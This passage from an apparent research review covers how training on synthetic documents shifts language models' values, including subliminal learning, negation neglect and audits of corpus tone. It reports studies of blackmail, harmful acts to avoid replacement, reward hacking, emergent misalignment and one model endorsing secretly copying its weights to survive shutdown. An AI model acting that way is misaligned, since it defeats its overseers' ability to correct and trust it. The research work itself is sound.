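For the questions in the first column, the team had generated about 2,800 documents per question of each type, all describing similar situations, so a low score there is close to what we would expect from training a model on the test. The second column is better evidence because its 1,503 questions came from a textbook for which the team wrote no documents. Harmful choices on those questions still fell from 40% to 6%.

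The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Stories of badly behaved AIs added 6 points in the first column and nothing in the second. Guessing on questions with two answers would score about 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may be poor evidence of a small model's leanings. The team had the resources for only one training run per variant.

The good examples still had an effect after assistant training. After identical assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of base-model training, which is much closer to document finetuning. The rate of harmful choices after assistant training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were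 present throughout.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a larger replication that changes how these results should be read. Researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained them to reason, with no safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. On most of the broader chat tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about good ones, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The three models showed no overall difference in tests where they acted as agents.

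OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether they described good or bad conduct. A researcher who compared only the well-behaved corpus with no corpus would have credited the improvement on the chat tests to the good example set by the AIs in the documents. The results from the corpus of badly behaved AIs made that explanation much less likely. They also show that models don't always imitate the AIs they read about, particularly in situations very different from those in the documents.

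### Training values on purpose

Anthropic's experiments with deliberate value training show that different kinds of document can train values directly. Besides the mix of constitution documents and fiction that cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, Kutasov and colleagues tried 14 million tokens of stories alone. They gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about AIs that followed it. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other situations in the tests. They then trained a second base model on the stories, followed by ordinary chat data. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chat data.

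A later batch of about 12,000 stories focused more on the AI character's inner life. The characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, while the narration explained what they were thinking. Adding these stories to the earlier documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know which feature of the stories was responsible, and says any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

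The non-fiction is more relevant to someone trying to write a neutral corpus. Its generation prompt called for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution and indifference to it, but required any words attributed to Claude to fit the constitution. Documents in this style, written to resemble ordinary web text, reduced misconduct more than the other types the team compared. A corpus can therefore be even-handed in tone and still train values, if the AI in it always behaves the same way.

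The team wrote sets of documents that framed claims about Claude in different ways. One framing, "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X", amounts to a demand. Another, "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X", is the only one that sounds like a plain fact. A third supplies a motive by saying that Claude itself has the preference. For each set, the team made a chat version in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. Under every framing, the documents did better than the chat versions on tests of whether the model knew the constitution and avoided making things up about it. The two formats were closer on open-ended questions about values.

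This comparison of formats doesn't establish that describing a behavior changes an AI's conduct less than prescribing it does. A researcher who replaces "Claude should protect fish" with "Claude tends to protect fish" has no reason to think the corpus has become neutral.

Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that knew the constitution better tended to blackmail less. That fits the idea that knowing about a role leads a model to adopt it. But the models that knew more had generally trained on more documents, which could have changed their behavior in other ways.

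### The same cheeses for different reasons

Documents can also determine which value a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an experiment involving cheese. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The paper's method trains a base model on documents about the spec, then finetunes it on conversations that show the desired behaviour.

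Two specs written for Llama 3.1 8B had the model prefer the same cheeses, but one explained the preferences by affordability and the other by support for America. One copy of the model trained on documents about the affordability spec, and another trained on documents about the pro-America spec. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents.

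The pro-America corpus trains a Llama model on descriptions of Llama's own values and, sometimes, examples of Llama acting on them. The researchers released it in a dataset also titled *Model Spec Midtraining*. It has 6,400 documents, and the samples are overwhelmingly about Llama itself: surveys of its food preferences, product reviews under its name, persona guidelines and transcripts of its conversations with users. One theme, with 1,400 documents, is called "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". It would therefore be a mistake to describe the result as a new belief about cheese leading to a new value.

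To test the effect of the documents alone, Li and colleagues included a documents-only arm, which trained models on the documents and on general instructions but not on the cheese conversations. These models learned the value in the spec less well than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations, which suggests that the conversations helped to bring it out.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the study on six models and put a number on that help. Let T be the rate at which a model shows the trait in question. The interaction is

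[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that were also trained on the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect on models that weren't. If the documents raise pro-American answers by 20 points in both cases, the interaction is zero, and the documents have instilled the value without relying on the cheese conversations.

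Of the twelve interactions (six models, two values each), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo had the largest, 0.199 for affordability, but only 0.010 for America. Llama had the opposite pattern, with 0.160 for America and −0.040 for affordability. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese conversations than with them. The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues used four. It still gives good reason to think that documents about a model's values often change those values on their own.

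Li and colleagues also applied the method to a more serious problem, in which an AI agent working in a company's email system learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. Training on documents about the spec and then finetuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Finetuning alone, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

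The explanations seem to matter. When a spec contained only rules, one of the models twisted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding reasons for the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%. Some of those reasons are factual, such as the limits on what an AI agent can know about its situation, so part of the improvement could have come from a change in the model's beliefs. But the documents presented the facts and prescriptions together, and the purpose of the experiment did not require separating them.

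### How much depends on examples

Leaving out demonstrations, as Hu and colleagues did, reduces direct value training but doesn't eliminate it. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one corpus the clerks follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, and in another they choose the cheapest crew. The models trained first on one corpus, then on cases where both policies lead to the same choice. The test used cases where the policies conflict.

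Without documents about the clerks, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 22% of conflicts. After training on the charter corpus, it did so in 65%. About half of that corpus was worked examples, in which a clerk works through a real case using the rules. When the team replaced these with an equal amount of general description, the model followed the charter in only 37% of conflicts, so about two thirds of the effect depended on the worked examples. The remaining 15 points are less certain, since each condition had one training run and comparable models without the documents ranged from 18% to 29%. Even if those points are real, they wouldn't be evidence for the belief route, because the general descriptions still presented following the charter as the clerks' purpose.

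The same study shows that a small change in training data can largely stop a model from acting in a role without erasing its knowledge of that role. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in 90% of conflicts. When the team replaced 2% of the later training examples with ones that chose the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

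Google DeepMind found a similar gap in 2026 when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a world in which Gemini has various good traits. Early versions could list the traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the team's safety tests, often adding to the gains from chat training.

To do this, the researchers had to remove some of the generator model's habits. One was the "conversion arc", in which a character is annoyed with Gemini and then realises it was right. Another was "propaganda", meaning corporate praise with little to support it. The researchers changed several things at once, so we don't know how much each habit mattered. But a generator model asked only to describe an AI's conduct evidently tends to evaluate it as well.

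### Which sentences disqualify a corpus

A corpus shouldn't count as factual if it describes how AI systems act, or should act, in the matter that the experiment later tests. A sentence must be removed if the model could make it true by changing its own behaviour, or if it expresses what someone wants from an AI or admires in one. These two tests catch most of the offending sentences. The table applies them to the fish corpus.

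| Sentence or passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injured fish avoid the place where they were hurt | Keep | It is true or false whatever the model does |
| Trawlers use AI cameras to count their catch | Keep | The AI makes no choice about the welfare of fish |
| AI assistants should protect fish | Remove | It prescribes the behaviour under test |
| Most AI assistants now advise against live gutting | Remove | The model can make it true by joining in |
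| Claude cares about fish | Remove | It attributes the value under test to the model |
| A short story in which a ship's computer frees the catch | Remove | It shows an AI acting on the value, and fiction can train values too |

Such passages can matter even when they are rare. In the pretraining study, documents about well-behaved AIs made up only about 1% of the text, though that was still billions of tokens. A researcher who suspects that such passages remain in the corpus can train on a version without them, as Kumar and colleagues did with a control corpus that removes descriptions of assistants.

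The rule is harder to apply when the claim under study is about AI. If the claim concerns an AI's circumstances, the documents can state it without describing how any AI responds. For example, a corpus could report that training environments have exploitable flaws without mentioning what Claude or any other model does about them. Any increase in hacking would then be the model's own response to that information. The reward-seeking experiments described earlier follow this rule by describing only what the authorities reward.

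Editing the documents can't separate belief change from direct value training if the claim they teach is about an AI's character. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's premise about naturally compassionate assistants describes the trait their test measures, so their experiment can't show that learning something about the rest of the world changed the model's values. Attributing the trait to another company's AI would only partly solve this, because Anthropic's stories were about AI characters in general and still changed how its models behaved.

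A model may also accept claims about what an AI is permitted to do without any effect on the conduct of interest. The finetuned model in *Shallow Beliefs* was much more likely than the original to agree that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour. It maintained this view under hostile prompting and in debate, and it judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers hoped that the belief would prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave more widely, but it did not. Stating the same idea in the prompt while the model learned to hack did keep misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

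## Tone, narrator and the model that writes the documents

If a researcher deletes every sentence about how AI systems behave from the fish corpus, many of the remaining documents will still have narrators who express attitudes toward fish or fishing, such as an angler who gives up the hobby in disgust or a columnist who mocks the fishing industry. A model trained on these documents could pick up those attitudes without learning anything about fish pain. It could also pick up traits of the model that wrote the documents, or start to answer like the kind of person who would write them.

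### Reactions to a late bus

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model can learn from expressive text that hardly ever states a claim. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a few core beliefs about the self shape a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. The team chose six such beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

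For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The team then trained a separate copy of each model on each belief's reactions. For example, one copy was trained only on the passing thoughts of someone who feels incapable.

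Clinicians wrote the test, which described everyday situations and offered six replies to each, one per belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Their main analysis used 60 situations that asked for something other than an immediate reaction, such as a rule for living, a way of coping or an explanation of what had happened. The ten models came from three families and had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. In all ten, the copies chose the reply matching the belief behind their training data more often after training, with the rate rising from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

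The team also trained copies of three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. Every copy trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the matching neutral copy did. But the neutral replies also raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Training on "worthy" reactions raised them by only 5 to 17 points more, so neutral replies alone can produce much of that change.

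Gloomy text might simply make a model gloomy. To check, Wu and colleagues modelled how training changed the log-probability of each reply relative to the other five:

change ≈ 0.18 × valence + 0.36 × trained belief + 0.17 × opposite belief

Valence is +1 for replies with the same positive or negative character as the trained belief and −1 for the rest. The other two terms are presumably 1 where they apply and 0 elsewhere. The belief and valence mattered about equally. The coefficient for the belief is twice the one for valence, but valence runs from −1 to +1, so the full gap between matching and opposite valence is also 0.36. The third term means that training on "incapable" reactions made "capable" replies likelier than other positive ones, perhaps because competence had become more salient.

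One check suggests that much of the effect came from the model becoming more likely to produce such sentences in any context. The researchers scored each reply again after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted that score from the reply's score in context. With this correction, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same valence.

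However, the training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. When factual questions came with the option "I don't know", the "incapable" copies chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" copies, even on questions that both could answer correctly. They probably weren't just copying the phrase from their training data, because it appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. It also appeared in 5 of the "worthless" reactions, which had a smaller effect on this task.

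The confound therefore works in both directions, because documents that only express an attitude can instil something that works like a belief. This complicates the test that keeps a corpus's wording but removes its claim. Suppose a researcher trains a copy of the model on indignant reactions to fishing that never mention pain, and the copy infers that fish feel pain. Part of its value shift then comes from that belief, and subtracting the whole shift from the main result would remove some of the effect under study. To detect this, the researcher should ask the copy about fish pain as well as fishing.

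A shift caused by tone should also appear on topics unrelated to the claim. A model that learned an indignant tone from the fish corpus may well sound more indignant about landlords and airlines, an effect that learning fish feel pain should not have. A comparison corpus with matching amounts of praise and blame, described in a later section, offers a more direct test.

### Putting the words in someone else's mouth

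A writer can avoid endorsing an attitude by attributing it to someone else. Wu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same sentences in four ways. The table shows the resulting shift towards the trained belief, in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
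| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attribution weakened the stance but didn't remove it, and even the worksheet produced 51% to 61% of the original shift. The smaller shifts don't seem to come from poorer learning of the sentences, because the loss on held-out text fell by similar amounts for all four formats in Llama, and Qwen learned the worksheet better than any other format. Changing "I" to "Sam" doesn't explain the pattern either, because the thought record is in the first person and still had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stance spreads most when the model produces it as its own reply, though the four formats also differ in other ways.

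Document finetuning never presents the documents as the model's own replies, so the lower three rows are the better guide to it. They suggest that a model will pick up less anger from documents that quote a furious campaigner than from training on angry replies of its own, but that it will still pick up some of it.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned only about the person quoted by asking it the same question about itself, that person and a stranger. Training on Sam's thoughts changed models' judgements about Sam a little more than their judgements about themselves. But their judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by a similar amount. If the models had learned only what Sam is like, their judgements about Jordan should have stayed the same.

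Narrators can also lend a claim authority. The appeals to trusted institutions that worked so well for Brazilek and Tidmarsh may add little to belief. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known experts, invented experts or none, the models believed the implanted facts about equally firmly. The two studies used different claims and models, but if both results hold more widely, leaving professors and institutes out of a corpus would reduce direct value training while barely weakening the belief.

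### Labels that fail

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling documents as false would stop models from believing them. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily tell that the labelled documents were untrustworthy, but they absorbed the content anyway.

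Mayne and colleagues (2026) study this problem as negation neglect, in which a model trained on text with a notice disowning a claim may learn the claim anyway. One possible reason is that the model is trained to predict every token, and the notice takes up only a few dozen, while the claim and its consequences take up hundreds. The model can reduce its loss by making the claim more likely everywhere, and the loss function doesn't require it to confine the claim to labelled documents.

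Models also handle negation badly in prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The models appear to suppress the original answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude, so they still give it when the suppression is too weak. This doesn't establish what happens during training, but it makes the failure of the notices less surprising.

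Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the prompt was removed, the trained model did not believe the facts. The researchers suspect that the training changed a role the model was playing rather than its usual character. A similar instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but did not fully prevent it.

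These experiments concerned facts, and attitudes may behave differently. Still, an editorial that condemns a column for calling anglers monsters also trains the model to predict what the column said. Researchers can check whether a label works by training one copy of the model on documents with the label and another on the same documents without it. If both copies show the same value shift, the label had no effect. The clearest sign of negation neglect would be a model that moves towards an attitude after training only on documents that reject it. Asking the model to assess the documents is a poor test, since Slocum and colleagues' models identified the false ones and still learned from them.

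### Traces of the generator model

Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. A word count is enough to detect this habit in a generator. When they asked the trained models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. The models had probably learned from the generator's wording that the claim was surprising, as well as learning the claim itself.

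It wouldn't detect subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, for example by prompting it to love cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the output and trained a student model on the rest. The student often picked up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of such a student's answers.

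Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, under suitable conditions, a training step on the teacher's output moves the student in a similar direction to the teacher, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models that started from independent weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

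*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a common origin for teacher and student helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Thousands of small student models were trained on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control, and how large their shift typically was.

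| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined. Results from training on numbers may not predict results from training on documents, because prose can carry more information. Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that found preferences passing between model families through filtered natural-language text.

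*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which most document finetuning also uses. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model.

Document finetuning resembles these experiments. Their teacher is often an ordinary model with a trait written into its prompt, and the generator in document finetuning is a model with the universe context in its prompt. A generator told that most users are exploitative might write everything a little more warily. A student from the same base model might then become wary even from training on passages about the weather. This is conjecture, but it would be a serious problem for contrastive SDF, because comparing two corpora cancels any trait that the generator shows in both, but not a trait that only one universe context brings out.

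The risk is greatest when a lab has one of its models write documents for another that descends from the same base model. Hu and colleagues' setup was probably safer, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote documents for a base version of the smaller Claude Haiku, and models of different sizes can't share starting weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between two sizes of Pythia. In their experiment, 18% of students were above every control, and the median rise among those students was 1.9 points.

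To test for this effect, researchers can keep the universe context in the generator's prompt but ask for documents on unrelated subjects. They then delete any passage that touches on the claim and train a copy on the rest. A value shift in that copy would suggest that the generator had influenced it through text unrelated to the claim. The test should also cover related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can acquire traits related to the teacher's. Researchers can also repeat the main experiment with a generator from a different model family, as the next section discusses.

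Testing the generator's own opinions is less informative. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give some teachers a preference for bears, then trained students to match the teachers' next-token probabilities. When the statements about bears were moved from the end of each document to the start, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but the students picked up substantially less of it.

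### Facts that suggest a speaker

Training on plain facts can change a model's persona if a particular kind of person would mention those facts. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. According to the persona selection account, this happens because a text full of such names probably has a 19th-century author, so training on it makes the model more likely to answer as one. In the same way, a fish corpus made up largely of newsletters from animal charities could turn a model into a campaigner, even if the newsletters were soberly written.

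Researchers can't reliably anticipate this by reading the corpus. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The search found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials (chance was 50%), and a frontier model did so in 86%. Because the search selected for surprising datasets, these figures don't show how often an ordinary corpus has hidden effects, but they suggest that researchers should have a strong model predict a corpus's side effects before training on it.

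Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

A persona shift should show up on subjects far from the corpus. If the model trained on fish documents also has new opinions about fur, zoos and taxes, fish pain alone probably isn't the reason. Training more gently won't solve the problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on answers that displayed a persona, such as someone who gives unsafe medical advice. They measured how often the persona appeared on the training topic (p_in) and on another topic (p_out), and found that

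Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For each pair of topics, much the same α and β fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so the persona spread less only when the model had also learned less of it on the training topic. Restricting training to the last three layers did reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy.

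Playing a character who believes something can look much like believing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the two using truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. They then tested claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an aether. These claims' scores rose by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14% of the time.

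More intensive character training raised the probe score for the same kind of claims by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. In an emergently misaligned version of Llama, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them rose by 0.28, and the model defended the false claims in its test 56% of the time. The probe and the defense rate rank the methods differently, so researchers need both. If the probe score barely moves and the model gives up the claim as soon as someone objects, the model is probably playing a role.

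### When the model does not believe the documents

A corpus of falsehoods may suggest a speaker who lies. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect but harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. With more clearly wrong mathematics answers, the model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

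For each of 12 real events, the team then generated two sets of answers asserting the same false outcome. The first prompt told the model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. The second described a coherent world in which the outcome had happened. The team removed both prompts before training. The coherent-world answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came to believe them more. Among models trained on answers from the first prompt, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the true outcome as true (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one exception). Content filters flagged at most 2.2% of each false dataset.

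Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on questions and answers, not documents. The universe contexts used in document finetuning resemble their milder coherent-world version. But document finetuning often implants false claims, and some models accept them only in part. Such a model might drift towards a dishonest persona, and a researcher could mistake the drift for an effect of believing the claim. Comparing belief with value shift across several claims or training runs would help to detect this mistake. The shift should generally be larger where belief is firmer if belief causes it, but largest where belief is weakest if disbelief causes it. Researchers can also train a copy of the model on documents in the same style that state the true fact, since any shift in that copy cannot come from being taught a falsehood.

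## Writing the documents and running the training

The universe context largely sets the tone of a corpus because the generator model writes every document from it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the team generated the context with Claude Opus 4.6, and two other Claude models then planned and wrote the documents. The context already contained the favourable verdict on reward hacking. Editing the documents one by one would not have removed that verdict, because they were written to spread it.

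### From universe context to finished corpus

A context for testing the belief route should contain only claims about the world that someone could check, such as "cod with an injured lip stop rubbing it after a painkiller". Researchers should remove verdicts ("the findings shamed the industry"), recommendations, characters who serve as examples, and any AI that acts on the matter under test. Deleting an opinion is safer than denying it. The line "this does not mean that people should stop fishing" introduces the idea of stopping into the corpus, and *Negation neglect* suggests that a model could learn that idea without the "not".

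Some claims contain a value judgment that no rewording can remove. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used SDF to teach a model that certain advanced language models count as moral persons in 2027. In a scenario about AI welfare, the trained model endorsed secretly copying its weights to survive shutdown. Calling something a moral person already means saying how others should treat it, so the documents couldn't teach the fact without the value. To study the effect of belief change, a researcher would do better to implant a claim about what such systems can do or remember and see whether the model draws the moral conclusion itself.

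The generator also needs a list of what to leave out. In their May 2026 notes for Apollo Research, Højmark and Scheurer call this list an "anti-universe". They added it to their prompt, along with randomly generated names, to stop repetitions such as the name "Sarah Chen". For the fish corpus, the list should cover calls to action, closing morals, expressions of surprise, and the "conversion arc" that Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes as a problem.

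The choice of genres also matters. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, describe a pipeline that plans 18 document types for each fact and crosses them with six registers, three lengths and four ways of bringing in the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. An attribution experiment should drop two of the registers, "enthusiast" and "instructional", because they call for attitudes and advice. Even without them, some documents will express feeling. For example, "That still stings" is the last line of one of their sample documents, which reports that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared.

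Cleaning the documents may weaken the belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that models acted on false facts more when the facts were presented in a narrative style, and narratives tend to have heroes. Slocum and colleagues found that replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, so a plain document should keep its technical terms. They also found that being consistent with the universe context and stating its content clearly mattered much more than realism. A dull laboratory report that states the claim clearly may therefore work nearly as well as a vivid feature article.

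Højmark and Scheurer recommend generating about five documents, reading them, revising the context and prompt, and repeating until the results look right. A revision pass over the full set can then remove leftover praise and blame. One pass is enough, since Slocum and colleagues found that a second left belief unchanged or slightly lower. The instructions for this pass need care because an editor model can also change the tone. Sutradhar and Roger's removes hedging along with placeholders, which probably strengthens belief but also makes the prose more emphatic.

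The last step is to have a model judge filter every document. Højmark and Scheurer suggest using such a judge to catch, among other things, unwanted implications for how the model should behave. Narrow questions work better than a general request to check for neutrality. Researchers can ask whether any sentence praises, blames or recommends, whether any character sets an example, and whether an AI makes a choice about fish. They should also record what the judge rejects. If it rejects a fifth of one corpus and a twentieth of another, the remaining documents may differ in genre as well as in their claims.

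### One passage, three ways

These three invented versions of a passage from the fish corpus all report how long cod stay conscious on deck, what a painkiller does, that cod feel pain, and that most crews don't stun them.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Loaded | Tragically, a trawler's victims spend up to an hour suffocating on deck. The courageous Dr Moen finally exposed the truth: give an injured cod a painkiller and it stops rubbing its wound. Cod feel pain, yet shamefully few crews bother to stun them. |
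| Mildly loaded | Cod can spend as long as an hour suffocating on deck. In a landmark trial, Dr Moen showed that an injured cod stops rubbing its wound after a painkiller. Cod feel pain, but most crews still fail to stun them. |
| Plain | Cod on deck lose consciousness after 20 to 60 minutes. In a trial at Dr Moen's laboratory, injured cod rubbed their wounds until they received a painkiller. Cod feel pain. Most crews do not stun them. |

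The first round of edits removes wording that a judge model will easily catch. "Tragically" and "shamefully" are value judgments, "courageous" presents Moen as a role model, and "finally exposed the truth" implies that someone was hiding it.

The second round takes more attention. "Landmark" is praise for the trial. The plain version uses "do not" in place of "still fail to", which implies that crews ought to stun their catch. It also gives the range of times instead of "as long as an hour", which is only the worst figure. The "but" before the last sentence implies that pain is a reason to stun fish. If a model trained on the plain version reaches that conclusion, it has made the connection itself, which is what the experiment is meant to detect.

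The plain version isn't perfectly neutral, because someone chose to put the sentence about crews right after the one about pain. The sentence about crews should be removed if the experiment doesn't need it.

"Victim" is harder to replace because it implies both that something harmed this creature and that the creature deserved better. When the victim is a cod, writing "cod" instead removes the judgement and loses little else. In a corpus about fraud, though, replacing "victim" with "person who lost money" also loses the fact that somebody cheated them. Whether "exploit" carries a judgement depends on the genre. Fisheries biologists call a stock exploited if people fish it, and security engineers call a piece of code an exploit, but in a newspaper the word implies wrongdoing. "Pain" has to stay, because "response to tissue damage" is a different and much weaker claim. The best remedy for a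 word that has to stay is to use it equally often in a comparison corpus.

### A blind audit

The people who wrote the prompts are poor judges of the documents because they know what they meant. Raters who don't know the hypothesis can better judge what the author of each document seems to value. For the fish corpus, each rater could choose between "this author wants more protection for fish" and "this author is content with current practice". The researchers should first hide the sentences that state the claim, because anyone who writes that fish feel pain will seem to care about them. If the remaining text doesn't reveal the author's values, raters should split close to 50–50.

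A 50–50 split could also mean that the raters were careless, so the sample should include some deliberately loaded documents. If raters don't spot those, their guesses about the rest are weak evidence. It also helps to use both people and models as raters, ideally with a model from a different family than the generator, because the generator may not detect patterns in its own writing.

Sample size limits what an audit can find. If there is no real lean, the result from 200 documents will fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so an audit of that size would very likely miss a true rate of 52%. But the model trains on all 10,000 documents, and over that many, 52% is four standard errors from chance. Showing raters 20 documents at a time makes a weak but consistent lean easier to see.

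Raters looking for an author's values will miss some flaws, however many documents they read. The model card for *sdf_can_detangle_em*, a project on emergent misalignment, reports two such flaws that its creators measured in their own corpora. Documents meant to differ in a person's character also differed in whom they blamed and in whether harm happened or somebody averted it. An author with the same values could have written either kind, but a model might learn different lessons from them. Researchers can catch these differences by having a judge record who is at fault in each story and how it ends, then comparing the totals across corpora.

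An audit will also miss traits that pass through unrelated text (subliminal learning) and anything the trained model detects but the raters don't. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models can infer so much about a text's origins that they should easily recognise synthetic documents as fabricated, and may treat their contents differently. The paper argues by analogy with other results on document quality, but this still gives a reason not to assume that the raters' verdict holds for the model.

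Using a second generator addresses some of these gaps. Hidden traits pass most easily between related models, so the generator should come from a different family than the model in training. Repeating the experiment with another generator also shows whether the result depends on one model's writing style. Generation is inexpensive. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and put the cost with GPT-4.1 Nano at $16.

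### Base model or finished assistant

Most teams train a finished assistant on the documents, because it can answer test questions straight away. Training a finished assistant does more damage than many of them assumed. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing four behaviours, such as bringing up animal welfare unprompted, then measured two things unrelated to those behaviours.

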